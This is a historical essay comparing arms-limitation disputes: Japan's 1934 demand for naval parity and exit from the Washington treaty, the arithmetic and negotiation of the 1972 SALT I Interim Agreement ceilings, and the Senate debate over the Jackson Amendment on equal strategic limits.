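Geography justified a larger fleet for Britain much better than for the United States, which could send most of its ships through the Panama Canal to the Pacific. In December 1934 the commander of the U.S. Fleet announced Pacific manoeuvres with 177 surface ships. Yet the United States had parity with Britain, which had far more territory and longer sea routes to protect. If such differences "necessarily dictate unequal navies", as Davis claimed, the American navy should have been smaller than the British one. But MacDonald told Atherton that equality between their two countries would never be an issue. This serious inconsistency in the Anglo-American case made Japan's demand harder to contain, because Japan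 could claim parity with the United States on grounds of security, and the United States insisted on parity with Britain.

The claim about home waters is weaker than it looks, because equal fleets could fully meet Davis's definition of equality of security, "superiority of defense in each country's own waters". If the United States and Japan had ten ships each, and either fleet would lose three crossing the Pacific to attack, the defender would have an advantage of 100 to 49 on either side of the ocean. This follows from Lanchester's square law, which makes fighting power proportional to the square of numbers.

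If the United States had ten ships to Japan's six and the same losses applied, a Japanese fleet attacking California would arrive with about four ships and face odds of nearly six to one. An American fleet would reach Japan with seven ships against six, an advantage of 49 to 36, so Japan would be inferior even in its own waters.

In practice the Americans might well have arrived with fewer than six ships, since they had the Atlantic to guard and no strong base near Japan. But Japan's security would then have depended on where the United States chose to place its ships, a choice it could change. Saito made a related objection in a November 1934 speech. According to Papers Past's *NO RATIOS*, he complained that people who spoke of equal defence in home waters imagined a war only on Japan's side of the ocean, never off the American coast.

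The American case becomes much stronger if security includes interests near Japan. The United States had the Philippines and Guam to defend, and it wanted to protect its trade and treaty rights in China. A fleet equal to Japan's could hardly do this from across an ocean. Joseph Grew (1934), the American ambassador in Tokyo, wrote in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that the United States could expect a hearing for its diplomacy in the Far East only by maintaining the naval ratios.

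Saito said that the real fear was of what Japan might do in China, and that nobody thought parity would make Americans or Britons anxious about their own national security. He was probably right about the fear, and it was reasonable after the Japanese army seized Manchuria, in northeastern China, in 1931. The Anglo-American argument is therefore stronger as a case for restraining Japan than as a deduction from equal security.

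Japan rejected the appeal to geography as a basis for allotting ships. Yamamoto wanted equal rights for all the powers, whatever the length of their coastlines or lines of communication. The reasoning, which Japanese officials left largely implicit, was that if needs determine the limits, somebody has to measure the needs. Davis's list included land and air forces, fortifications, distances, coastlines, outlying possessions and the "extent and complexity of responsibilities", but he did not say how much each should count. A government could use such a list to defend almost any ranking of navies, including the existing one, and counting responsibilities favours powers that already have empires.

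This is a good objection to Davis's confidence in the existing ratios, but it does not establish that every state should have the same ceiling, since needs that are hard to measure may still differ greatly. A common limit would also have left Britain no stronger than any one of its possible enemies and weaker than any two that built up to the limit. Davis pointed out that the proposal was itself a ratio, one of parity regardless of needs.

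The Japanese position was also inconsistent. Japan wanted to drop the lower ratio, but Matsudaira told Simon that it would probably favour keeping the ban on new fortifications in the Pacific. Kato Tomosaburo had obtained that ban in 1922 as compensation for accepting the ratio.

### The end of the naval treaties

Saito handed Hull the formal notice terminating the Washington treaty on 29 December 1934, with a note explaining Japan's reasons. In the note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito said that Japan had wanted all the powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. Hull accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. Because the treaty required two years' notice, it stayed in force until the end of 1936.

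The conference opened in London in December 1935. On 15 January 1936 Admiral Nagano Osami restated the case for a common upper limit, the other delegations rejected it, and Japan withdrew. Its spokesman blamed the others' "adamant opposition", according to Papers Past's *JAPAN WITHDRAWS*. The Washington treaty and the London treaty of 1930 both expired on 31 December 1936.

### Why Japan left

Japan's stated grievance was the unequal ratio, and it was an old one. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that Kato Kanji swore in 1922 that war with America had started on the day Japan accepted 60 percent. But Japan observed that ratio for more than a decade. Its demand rose from 70 percent in 1930 to parity in 1934, although the battleship ratio had not changed and the London treaty had improved its position in other ships. The ratio alone cannot explain why Japan asked for so much more.

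Naval politics explains more of the change. By 1934 Kato's faction was dominant, and according to the Naval Institute nobody in Tokyo dared to oppose the admirals. But the navy was divided. *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* reports that in June 1935 several senior officers hoped to moderate the demands of younger ones. Grew suspected that Osumi supported the younger group partly to keep order in the fleet. The navy was also competing with the army. The Dutch minister in Tokyo had told Grew that the navy wanted to emulate the army's deeds to avoid losing standing with the public.

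The conquest of Manchuria had given the army that standing. It also made compromise with other powers harder, because any increase in Japan's relative strength now seemed likely to help it expand further. Ernest Andrade (1966), in *UNITED STATES NAVAL POLICY IN THE DISARMAMENT ERA, 1921-1937*, concludes that the more fundamental the antagonism between nations, the less likely they were to agree on naval disarmament. His conclusion fits the contrast between 1922 and 1936, but it leaves open whether the conquest caused the navy's demand or mainly ensured that the other powers would refuse it.

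Changes in industrial power are a less convincing explanation, at least if the claim is that Japan now expected to win a building race. Admiral Kobayashi Seizo, a possible next navy minister, told the American naval attaché in 1935 that Japan could not possibly compete with the United States. Grew reported that the army and navy were taking about 47 percent of the national budget. But the rate of American construction had changed. The United States had let its fleet fall below the treaty limits, and Grew believed that Japanese policy assumed it would never build up to them. Then in 1934 Congress authorised more than a hundred ships. If Japan stayed in the treaty, its actual naval strength would now fall towards 60 percent of America's.

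Grew wrongly expected this programme to bring Japan back to the negotiating table. The programme may even have made the treaty less attractive. The financial argument for limitation had also weakened, since by the mid-1930s governments saw spending on warships as a way to revive their economies.

Most plausibly, the ratio caused the grievance, and factional politics and the aftermath of Manchuria turned it into a demand on which Japan would not compromise. Internal Japanese records could test this. If status was decisive, they should show that ministers were willing to limit construction in return for equality on paper. Japan's rejection of the British offer counts against that, though not conclusively. If the navy cared mainly about its chances in battle, its planners should have had a ratio in mind that they would accept. According to the Evening Post, the Japanese delegation in November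 1934 denied a rumour that it would accept 5:4:4, with Britain ahead and Japan level with the United States, and said that it opposed ratios in any form. This suggests that the planners had no such ratio in mind, but nobody had formally offered Japan those terms.

If Manchuria was the main cause, the demand for parity should first appear in the navy's papers after September 1931, along with arguments about China. If factional politics was the main cause, the demand should follow the removal of officers who supported the treaties. Because these events came close together, the reasons officials gave one another would be more useful than the dates for identifying the cause. Those reasons may appear in the file on the Privy Council's decision of 19 December 1934 to end the Washington treaty, which the Japan Center for Asian Historical Records (JACAR) catalogues as *Resolution of Privy Council*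 (1934). Public statements are a poor substitute. Grew noticed that while naval authorities insisted that Japan could not defend its shores with less than parity, the Japanese press was boasting that Japan's navy could already defeat the American one.

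## The freeze: the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972

Japan left the naval treaties because its ceilings were lower than its rivals', but in 1972 the United States accepted lower ceilings than the Soviet Union under a freeze it had itself suggested. On 9 January 1971 Henry Kissinger proposed to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, pairing a limit on missile defences with a freeze on new ICBM launchers, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. Kissinger and Nixon kept these talks secret from senior American national security officials. Submarines were added to the negotiations later and caused most of the difficulty in the final stage.

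### What the agreement required

The Interim Agreement has eight short articles, a protocol and a set of statements, all printed in the FAS copy. Article I barred both sides from starting to build more fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, although they could finish silos already under construction. The article did not cover mobile launchers. The American delegation had wanted to ban these, but it dropped the proposal and declared that the United States would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

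Under Article II, neither party could convert launchers for light or old missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones. In practice this restricted the Soviet Union, whose SS-9 had no American counterpart. The two sides never agreed on what made a missile heavy. They agreed that a silo's dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent, but that limit was ambiguous. A 15 percent increase in depth alone adds 15 percent to the silo's volume, while the same increase in both depth and width adds 52 percent (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.52). In *The Aftermath of SALT*, a critical account from November 1972, Schneider reports that the defense secretary and the head of the American delegation disagreed about which figure was right.

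Article III limited submarine launchers and modern missile submarines to the numbers finished or under construction when the agreement was signed. A party could, however, add a submarine launcher if it retired an ICBM launcher of a type deployed before 1964, or a launcher on an older submarine. The party had to start dismantling the old launcher when the new submarine began sea trials. Article IV let both sides modernize their missiles.

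The remaining articles dealt with verification, consultation and further talks. Each side would verify the other's compliance by its own technical means, chiefly satellites, and neither would interfere with the other's means. The agreement ran for five years from 3 October 1972, and a party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

### The arithmetic of the ceilings

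Because each new submarine launcher above a baseline replaced an old launcher, trading in moved weapons from land to sea without changing the total.

| Launchers allowed | Land-based | Submarine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, no trading in | 1,618 | 740 | 2,358 |
| Soviet Union, after trading in 210 | 1,408 | 950 | 2,358 |
| United States, no trading in | 1,054 | 656 | 1,710 |
| United States, after trading in 54 | 1,000 | 710 | 1,710 |

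The protocol gives all the submarine figures, but the agreement froze land-based launchers without stating how many there were. The figure of 1,618 Soviet launchers is an American estimate. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972) counted 1,527 in service on 1 October 1972 and 91 under construction.

The 210 old launchers are the difference between 950 and 740. The CIA counted only 209 old ICBM launchers, so the last old launcher would have to come from a submarine. If it came from a diesel submarine, which the baseline of 740 left out, the Soviet Union would keep 1,409 land-based launchers and have a total of 2,359. Kissinger used that total in March 1973, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*. The reference article *SALT Treaties* gives 2,348, which matches neither calculation and may be a slip.

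The United States could trade in 54 launchers, which held old Titan missiles. The protocol allowed it three more submarines, for a maximum of 44, but three boats of the existing type would carry only 48 missiles. They would bring the American total to 704 launchers at sea, and reaching 710 would require larger boats. In June 1972 Kissinger reminded Nixon that he had written to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that America had no plans to build the three boats during the freeze (State Department's *Conversation Among President Nixon, the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*).

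The Soviet Union also had two submarine ceilings, 62 modern boats and 950 launchers, and it was unlikely to reach both. By October 1972 it had 31 Y-class boats, with 16 launchers each, in service or nearly ready. The new D-class boats had only 12 each. If every later boat also had 12, a fleet of 62 would carry 868 launchers. However, the ceilings left out older types of missiles on diesel submarines. Schneider counted 22 such submarines with three launchers each, which would raise the maximum from 950 to 1,016.

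### How the Soviet baseline rose to 740

The baseline of 740 launchers was more than the Americans thought the Soviet Union had. *Memorandum From Philip Odeen and Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council*, sent to Kissinger in the spring of 1972, said that the Soviet Union probably had 41 modern boats, finished or under construction, with about 604 launchers. Another 30 or so launchers on the older nuclear-powered H class bring the total to about 634. The Soviet Union could therefore add roughly 100 launchers before it had to retire any.

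The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* records Kissinger explaining in Moscow on 25 May, the day before the signing, how the Americans had reached 62 boats. They started with the 41 to 43 they thought existed and added the boats that the Soviet Union could build by trading in old launchers. At 16 launchers a boat, about 100 launchers on older submarines are worth six boats and 209 old ICBM launchers are worth thirteen, which brings 43 boats to 62.

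The Soviet side said it already had 48 modern submarines. Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet Council of Ministers, multiplied by 16 launchers per submarine to get 768. Kissinger did not believe him, and warned that the Senate would reject an agreement that let the Soviet Union keep building without retiring anything. The two sides settled on 740 launchers, including those on H-class submarines but not on diesel submarines. That left about 710 for modern submarines, the same as the American maximum, and Kissinger said this would give the arrangement a certain symmetry.

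American intelligence may have contributed to the high baseline. The agencies had reported that Soviet submarine construction was speeding up, and officials passed the estimates to the Soviet Union through press leaks and remarks at the talks. Later photographs showed that construction had slowed while the yards modified the design. Odeen and Sonnenfeldt concluded that the inflated figures had confused the Soviet negotiators. The Americans would have found it awkward to insist on a low count after giving out a higher one, although there is no direct evidence that their estimates led to the Soviet claim of 48.

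### Why Washington signed

The United States had deployed no additional missile launchers since 1967. According to FAS's *SALT 1*, Soviet ICBMs rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the SALT I negotiations, and Soviet submarine launchers quadrupled. Delay therefore put Washington at a disadvantage. According to figures Van Cleave gave the Senate, the Soviet Union had about 1,450 ICBMs and 400 submarine missiles finished or under construction in May 1971. A freeze at that point would have held it to about 1,850 launchers, but the 1972 ceilings were more than a quarter higher.

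Washington had also looked for a way to add submarine launchers. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, that Nixon's main goal was to deploy them quickly and that the Pentagon's plan would not achieve this. The plan was to speed up work on a new submarine, later named Trident, but it would still not be ready until the late 1970s. Kissinger said in June 1972 that he had met the Joint Chiefs of Staff three times about a crash programme and they had told him it could not be done.

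Nixon gave another reason in private. In the White House's *Memorandum for Al Haig* (1972), written six days before the signing, he said that the agreement was in America's interest because Congress would not fund a continued race in offensive or defensive missiles. This weakens Van Cleave's objection that the forecasts ignored the extra $15 billion a year Nixon had talked of spending, because Nixon evidently doubted he could get the money. The forecasts' assumption of a weak American response was probably more realistic than Nixon's public threat.

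The five-year term suited the United States as well. During the Moscow summit, Kissinger pointed out to his deputy that the freeze would hold down Soviet numbers for exactly the period before Trident could start adding to American ones (*Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*). Dobrynin had noticed this in February, when he told Kissinger that it would be hard to explain in Moscow why a freeze was not simply a device to stop a Soviet programme while the Americans prepared a new one (State Department's *Editorial Note*).

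The Soviet Union had its own reasons to accept this. The CIA thought that the agreements gave the Soviet Union worldwide recognition as America's strategic equal, one of its main foreign policy aims since the war. The Soviet Union also kept most of what it was building. On 1 October 1972 it had 2,043 launchers in service, including some on diesel submarines that the ceilings didn't cover, so its operational force could grow by at least 315 as it finished silos and submarines.

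### What offset the Soviet lead

The Soviet ceilings on launchers were 38 percent higher than the American ones. The administration argued that other asymmetries offset this gap. Kissinger told the National Security Council in March 1973 that SALT I had given the Soviets "quantitative advantages in return for our qualitative advantage".

Bombers were the easiest advantage to count, and the agreement did not limit them.

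| In service, 1972 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,527 |
| Submarine launchers | 656 | 516 |
| Heavy bombers | about 450 | about 145 |
| Total | about 2,160 | about 2,190 |

Kissinger's office put the Soviet bomber force at about 190, apparently because it included some 50 aircraft that the CIA listed as tankers. Kissinger later gave the American bomber total as 550, including 110 in storage. On either count, the two countries had nearly equal forces in service in 1972. Most of the Soviet advantage in the agreement came from launchers that were still under construction or not yet begun. When Kissinger added bombers to the full ceilings in 1973, the Soviet lead was about 2,500 to 2,260, or 11 percent.

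The balance in warheads favoured the United States much more heavily. Its MIRV programme would put about 2,100 warheads on Minuteman, its main land-based missile. It also planned to equip 31 submarines with Poseidon missiles, each able to carry ten warheads, for up to 4,960 more. With one warhead for each of the remaining missiles, the planned force comes to about 7,300. The programme was only partly complete in 1972, but the Soviet Union had not yet tested a MIRV, so its missiles in service could attack only about 2,000 separate targets. American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether a three-warhead version of the SS-9 was in service, but they agreed that its warheads could not be aimed independently if it was.

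The geographical offset was harder to measure. American submarines used bases in Europe and the Pacific, while Soviet boats had a longer voyage to their patrol areas. If American boats could spend 60 percent of their time within range of their targets and Soviet boats 40 percent, fleets of 41 American and 62 Soviet boats would each keep about 25 in position. These percentages are hypothetical, but they show how large a difference in time within range would offset the Soviet advantage in numbers.

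The Soviet delegation formally claimed compensation for American bases and for the submarines of America's allies, and said that the agreement provided only part of it. On 24 May the American delegation replied that it did not accept these considerations as valid. The next day in Moscow, Kissinger told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that the 50 percent margin in submarines was "a compensation for geographic inequality". On 26 May the American delegation repeated its rejection. The United States thus used the Soviet argument to reach an agreement while officially rejecting it, probably because accepting a general right to compensation would have opened its bases and aircraft in Europe to negotiation in the next round.

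### Was the forecast for 1977 sound?

According to Van Cleave, officials defended the agreement by predicting that without it the Soviet Union would build 1,000 more ICBM launchers over five years, raising its total from 1,618 to about 2,600. Kissinger's office expected modern submarines to carry more than 1,000 missiles as well. The Soviet Union would then have had over 3,600 launchers in 1977, compared with 2,358 under the freeze. Most of the difference came from the forecast for land-based missiles.

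That forecast was weak because adding 1,000 launchers in five years requires 200 a year, about the average rate during the talks, and the programmes behind that average were ending. The Soviet Union had stopped deploying the SS-9 in 1970. According to Van Cleave, the Defense Department's report for 1972 said that the Soviet Union might have completed construction for all three of its current types of ICBM. In October the CIA agreed that the large deployment programmes of the 1960s had "run their course".

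The CIA made its estimate after the agreement had banned new silos, so the estimate cannot show what the Soviet Union would have done without a ban. The 91 silos under construction were also of new types, which might have been the start of another large programme. That is a reason to think more silos were possible, but it is not enough to predict 200 a year.

The submarine forecast was better founded, and part of the disagreement about it probably came from whether unfinished boats were counted. The Soviet Union had 41 to 43 modern boats finished or under construction in May 1972. Adding eight or nine a year for five years gives 81 to 88, close to the 80 to 85 that Kissinger's office predicted. Van Cleave's lower figure of 66 to 69 came partly from a Defense Department projection of 41 or 42 boats by the end of 1973. That projection must have covered only finished boats, since the total with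 unfinished ones was already that high. About a dozen boats were in the construction halls in early 1972. If there were as many in 1977, adding them to Van Cleave's figure gives 78 to 81.

The estimated reduction therefore depends on whether the ceiling of 62 covered unfinished boats. Van Cleave thought that the Soviet Union could have any number under construction when the agreement ended. If he was right, the freeze prevented only a handful of boats from entering service by 1977, compared with about 20 if the ceiling did cover unfinished boats. Both estimates assume that the yards kept up their earlier rate, which the slowdown in the photographs makes less certain.

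The Soviet Union would have lost little by retiring old missiles to build the last submarines. Of the 209 old ICBM launchers, 134 stood in the open, unprotected by silos, and the CIA saw signs that the Soviet Union might already be closing some of them.

The administration's better defence was that even a small reduction in Soviet forces was worth having if the United States gave up nothing for it. This did not depend on a forecast of 3,600 launchers. Van Cleave replied that the United States had given up ways to protect Minuteman. In 1970 the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, had told Senator Jackson that if Soviet missiles came to threaten Minuteman, the proposal then under discussion would let the United States build up to 250 large missiles in hardened silos or move missiles to sea. The 1972 freeze ruled out the first option and restricted the second. The accompanying treaty on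 missile defence allowed only one defended ICBM site, and the Americans had unilaterally renounced mobile ICBMs for as long as the agreement lasted. These were real concessions, though the United States had no programme ready for any of the new launchers and Congress was unlikely to pay for one soon.

### Would the offsets last?

In 1922 Japan had accepted fewer ships in return for a ban on new American bases in the western Pacific, and the treaty included both terms. The Interim Agreement codified the Soviet advantage in launchers but did not preserve the American advantage in warheads, which would last only until the Soviet Union developed its own MIRVs.

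CIA director James Schlesinger explained the danger to Nixon in March 1973. Soviet ICBMs could carry about four times the payload of American ones, and payload limits how many warheads a missile can carry. With American technology, the Soviet Union could put 20 warheads on each large missile and six on each small one. The agreement allowed it about 313 large missiles and 1,030 small ones of the SS-11 class, which together could carry over 12,000 warheads. Schlesinger thought the Soviet Union was more likely to choose fewer and more powerful warheads, 12 on each large missile and three on each small one, for a total of about 6,850.

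Minuteman could carry at most 3,000 warheads, three on each missile, but Poseidon would give the United States many more at sea. If the Soviet Union put no MIRVs on its submarines, the two missile forces would have roughly 8,200 and 7,900 warheads, and the Soviet Union would have far more land-based warheads, which could best attack silos. Bombers would not fully make up for this because, as Kissinger said, they were useful for retaliation but too slow for a surprise attack on missiles.

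But Schlesinger expected the Soviet Union to need about two and a half years from its first MIRV test to deployment, and to have a large force only in the early 1980s. The agreement was due to expire in October 1977, so the exchange of launchers for warheads was defensible for those five years but would become much harder to defend if the ceilings stayed in place longer. The Soviet side had already asked to make them permanent, according to Elliot Richardson, Laird's successor as defense secretary.

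The geographical handicap was also temporary, since the extra submarines that the Soviet Union had obtained to compensate for it would themselves reduce it. The D-class submarines now being built would carry a missile with a range of about 4,300 miles, much longer than that of its predecessor. They could therefore threaten the United States from closer to their own ports and would lose less patrol time in transit.

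### Did the freeze push competition into warheads?

The agreement left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile and to expand their bomber forces, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* points out. Senator Jackson predicted on the day of the signing that the agreement would lead to an "accelerated technological arms race". Jackson's remedy, equal ceilings on launchers, would not have limited warheads either.

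The competition in MIRVs began before the freeze. The American programme was well under way before 1972, and work on the next Soviet missiles had also begun. The Soviet Union first tested two of its three new ICBMs after the signing, but such missiles take years to develop. Van Cleave told Jackson that he expected the Soviet Union to concentrate on modernizing its forces with or without the agreement, and that replacing its existing missiles could occupy almost all of its ICBM industry.

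There is better evidence that the freeze strengthened the case for programmes already in progress. Nixon told his staff to assure conservative senators that he would proceed at the "fastest pace possible" with MIRVs, Trident, a new bomber and anything else the agreement did not cover. The defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs made their support conditional on such programmes. The CIA believed the agreements would in some respects reinforce the pressure in Moscow for vigorous arms programmes, because Soviet leaders wanted a strong position in the next talks and new options if the talks failed. But it also believed Brezhnev would not want to endanger the agreements, because he had staked his reputation on them.

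Measuring the effect would require the dates and numbers each side had planned for its MIRVs before May 1972, and the changes officials later made because of the freeze. The American statements show what officials promised in order to win support, but not that the United States deployed any warheads it would not otherwise have deployed.

John D. Maurer argues in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) that American leaders used SALT to channel nuclear competition toward areas of American advantage. The record of March 1973 supports this for warheads. In it, Kissinger recalled that Nixon had rejected moves four years earlier to limit the American MIRV programme in its infancy, and called this a very wise decision. In 1970 the United States did propose banning MIRV testing and deployment, which would have left it ahead in knowledge. The Soviet Union wanted to ban production and deployment instead,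 but refused the inspections needed to check production.

Maurer's argument fits the launcher ceilings less well, because the administration negotiated them from a weak position. Nixon had tried to get more submarines quickly, and he accepted a lower number after the Pentagon and Congress left him with no way to build them.

By March 1973 Kissinger thought the United States had perhaps a year and a half to restrain Soviet MIRVs, because once testing began an agreement would be impossible to verify. He told Nixon that they had to choose between seeking equality with the Soviet Union and trading a Soviet lead in numbers for an American lead in technology. William Rogers, the secretary of state, observed that if they let the Soviet Union keep its advantage in payload, the United States would always have to stay ahead in technology.

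## The demand for equal ceilings: the Jackson Amendment

In 1934 Japan asked for a common upper limit on fleets, and the United States replied that countries with different needs should have different navies. In 1972 Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, took a position much closer to Japan's. He could tolerate ceilings of 1,710 missile launchers for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union for five years, but he wanted the next treaty to set the same limits for both. His opponents in the Senate argued, much as American diplomats had to Japan, that a fair comparison had to include geography, bases and weapon quality.

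### What Congress asked for

Nixon had sent the Interim Agreement to Congress for approval by joint resolution. Jackson's amendment added a section to that resolution, which became Public Law 92-448. According to the Congressional Record (1972), Congress "urges and requests the President to seek a future treaty" that would not hold American "intercontinental strategic forces" below the limits set for Soviet ones.

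The resolution had the force of law, but the clause on equal limits only made a request. It did not alter the Interim Agreement or bind the Soviet Union, and it left the president free to negotiate unequal limits. The amendment's force came from its support in the Senate. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can always block one, and Jackson's amendment had 44 sponsors. Jacob Javits, a Republican who opposed it, warned that a vote for the amendment would not only advise the president but also commit each senator personally to a policy.

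The amendment's wording ruled out a lower ceiling for the United States but would have permitted a higher one. Jackson read it as a demand for equal limits, and cited the treaty on missile defences, which allowed each side the same number of sites, interceptors and radars. The amendment did not oblige the United States to build anything. Senator Sam Ervin, who supported it, said that it preserved the right to match Soviet forces if the country wanted to.

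Two other clauses drew less attention. Under the first, failure to reach a fuller agreement within five years could jeopardize the country's supreme national interests if it made American deterrent forces vulnerable. The Interim Agreement also used the phrase "supreme national interests" for its grounds for withdrawal. The second clause called for a vigorous programme of weapons research and modernization, which Schneider counted as a commitment by Congress.

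### The White House and the votes

The White House supported the amendment after some bargaining. A Baltimore Sun editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record in August 1972 reported that the administration had given no hint of accepting numerical equality until the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the agreements without reservations. Jackson then dropped a separate proposal threatening to abrogate the Interim Agreement if the Soviet Union pursued a huge buildup, and the administration backed his amendment.

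Jackson said that his amendment excluded American nuclear forces in Europe from the calculation. On 9 August the White House press secretary, Ronald Ziegler, said that the administration, which had endorsed the amendment, did not endorse this interpretation and would leave the question to the negotiators. Senators wondered why the administration had endorsed the amendment at all. John Pastore, who voted for it, thought that officials knew they had "picked up the short end of the stick" in Moscow and would not say so publicly. Edmund Muskie, who voted against it, said that the administration's motives remained unclear.

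On 14 September the Senate rejected three broader versions before adopting Jackson's.

| Proposal | What it asked for | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulbright | Negotiation on the basis of "overall equality, parity, and sufficiency", counting all relevant factors | 38 | 48 |
| Symington | Jackson's text without the word "intercontinental", so that forces based abroad would count | 38 | 51 |
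| Muskie | Overall equality in nuclear strength and a sufficient American defence | 35 | 55 |
| Jackson | No lower American limit on intercontinental forces | 56 | 35 |

Support for Jackson's own interpretation was slightly lower than the last vote count. Seven of the 56 had also voted for at least one of the broader versions. One of them, Charles Percy, said he would have preferred "overall equality" but found Jackson's language open enough to accept. The other 49 had voted for none of the alternatives.

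The Senate then passed the whole resolution by 88 votes to 2, according to the vote database Voteview. The House had approved a version without Jackson's language in August, and on 25 September it accepted the Senate's text by 308 to 4, as Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594* records. Nixon signed it five days later. Because these votes were on the agreement as a whole, the large majorities are weak evidence of support for equal ceilings.

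### Jackson's argument and the replies

The case for the amendment, put together from Jackson's speech and those of his supporters, runs as follows:

1. Unequal limits that are tolerable for five years would be dangerous if they became permanent.
2. The American lead in technology, which offset the Soviet lead in numbers, would not last.
3. Visible inferiority would weaken America's alliances and invite Soviet pressure.
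4. A lasting treaty should therefore set equal limits on intercontinental forces.

Against the first premise, Muskie argued that nothing would become permanent without the Senate's consent. Even without the amendment, the United States could reject a bad treaty, let the Interim Agreement expire or build more weapons. He was right about the law, but a temporary limit can become the starting point for the next negotiation, and the Soviet side later asked to make its higher ceilings permanent. Jackson therefore had some reason to object before the talks began.

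The evidence favoured Jackson's second premise, that a treaty could guarantee the Soviet Union more launchers but could not guarantee the United States better ones. Kissinger had said in June that America's two-to-one lead in warheads would last through the five years of the agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, had put the American lead in technology at 18 to 24 months. Both statements are compatible with Jackson's view, because he was worried about a treaty that would last much longer.

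However, equal numbers of launchers would not solve the problem Jackson described, because the larger payload of Soviet missiles would eventually let them carry more warheads. He said that equality should take account of payload, but the amendment did not mention it. He opposed broader limits on quality because the United States could not tell how many warheads a Soviet missile carried or how accurate it was, whereas satellites could count silos and submarines.

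The third premise is the hardest to test. Senator Robert Dole cited the naval treaties as evidence for it. In his account, Japan accepted the London limits of 1930 because it expected the other powers to contain it, and abandoned them once Britain and the United States had failed to resist its expansion in China. But Britain and the United States had higher ceilings than Japan. If the story is right, their advantage on paper neither led them to act nor deterred Japan, which suggests that political will matters more than the ratio. Dole largely said this himself when he called for the will to remain strong and warned against treating arms limitation as a "numbers game".

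### Do numbers matter once both sides can retaliate?

William Fulbright, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, challenged the whole argument. If each country could destroy the other after being attacked, he said, extra missiles served no purpose. He cited estimates that Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, had given Congress in 1968. The equivalent of 400 megatons, delivered on Soviet targets, would kill about 74 million people and destroy 76 percent of Soviet industry. Four times as much would raise the deaths by about half and the industrial damage by one percentage point. Fulbright put each side's arsenal at around 4,000 equivalent megatons.

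He also quoted John Stennis, a sponsor of Jackson's amendment, who had told the Senate in June that the missiles from ten Poseidon submarines could destroy nearly three quarters of Soviet industry. The United States had 41 missile submarines.

Ervin answered that weapons deter only if they survive, and recalled how much of the navy the Japanese had destroyed in a day at Pearl Harbor. Fulbright replied that no responsible person believed the Soviet Union could sink 40 submarines, or even ten, in a surprise attack. Fulbright clearly had the stronger argument about submarines, but missiles in silos were more vulnerable, and the amendment mentioned the survival of American forces.

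Equal numbers of launchers do not make silos safe, because the advantage of striking first also depends on how many warheads each missile carries. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and one warhead has a 70 percent chance of destroying a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 1,000 destroys about 700 silos and has no missiles left, while the victim has 300. If every missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two at each silo and destroy 91 percent of them (1 − 0.3²). This takes 2,000 warheads, or 667 missiles, which leaves the attacker with 333 missiles and the victim with 90.

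Fulbright's argument shows that the United States did not need equal launchers to deter an all-out attack, and the example shows that equal launchers would not have protected its silos. Neither refutes the claim that governments would see a lower number as weakness. Fulbright himself quoted Nixon's definition of a sufficient force, which in political terms meant enough to keep the United States and its allies from being coerced. Whether a lead in launchers could be used to coerce anyone depended on what leaders in Moscow, Washington and allied capitals believed about it, and the debate produced little evidence of those beliefs.

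The argument that numbers hardly mattered left the amendment's opponents to explain why they resisted equal ones. Fulbright said the demand would convince the Soviet Union that Washington was not negotiating seriously. Muskie called Jackson's formula "a prescription for an accelerated arms race". He said that insisting on numerical equality would either wreck the talks or lead both sides to build until they matched in every kind of weapon.

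### What counted towards equality

Everyone in the debate favoured equality of some kind, and so did the Soviet Union. Senator Frank Church recalled that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, repeatedly returned to the principle when they met in 1971. The amendment did not say what the two countries should have in equal amounts, and its supporters interpreted it in different ways.

Jackson wanted to count ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and long-range bombers, with some allowance for payload, and said each side should be free to choose its own mix. Ervin spoke as though the United States must have the right to equality in each of the three categories. Stennis wanted to balance launchers, warheads, destructive power and the growth a treaty would permit. Stuart Symington, an opponent and a former secretary of the air force, noticed that "intercontinental," read strictly, might cover only land-based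 missiles.

These readings could lead to very different treaties. If only the combined total had to be equal, the Soviet Union could keep its lead in ICBMs and the United States its lead in bombers. Equality in each category would require the Soviet Union to scrap ICBMs or allow the United States to build more. Equality in warheads would require the United States to give up its largest advantage.

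The longest dispute was over American aircraft in Europe, in Asia and on carriers, which could reach Soviet territory although they were not intercontinental. Church compared the amendment to weighing gold with some of the American weights left off the scale. Symington said American fighters could reach Moscow with one refuelling, carrying bombs many times more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima. He and Fulbright said the United States had almost 10,000 nuclear weapons in foreign countries.

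Jackson replied that most of these were mines, artillery shells and air-defence weapons. He put the number of aircraft that could survive a Soviet strike and then hit Soviet targets at "perhaps a few tens". The aircraft operated from some 40 bases, which the United States could lose, as it had lost bases in France and Libya. Jackson was counting aircraft by how many would survive but missiles by how many existed, and Symington challenged the inconsistency. If vulnerable aircraft did not count, he asked, should the Minuteman missiles stop counting once large Soviet missiles could destroy them?

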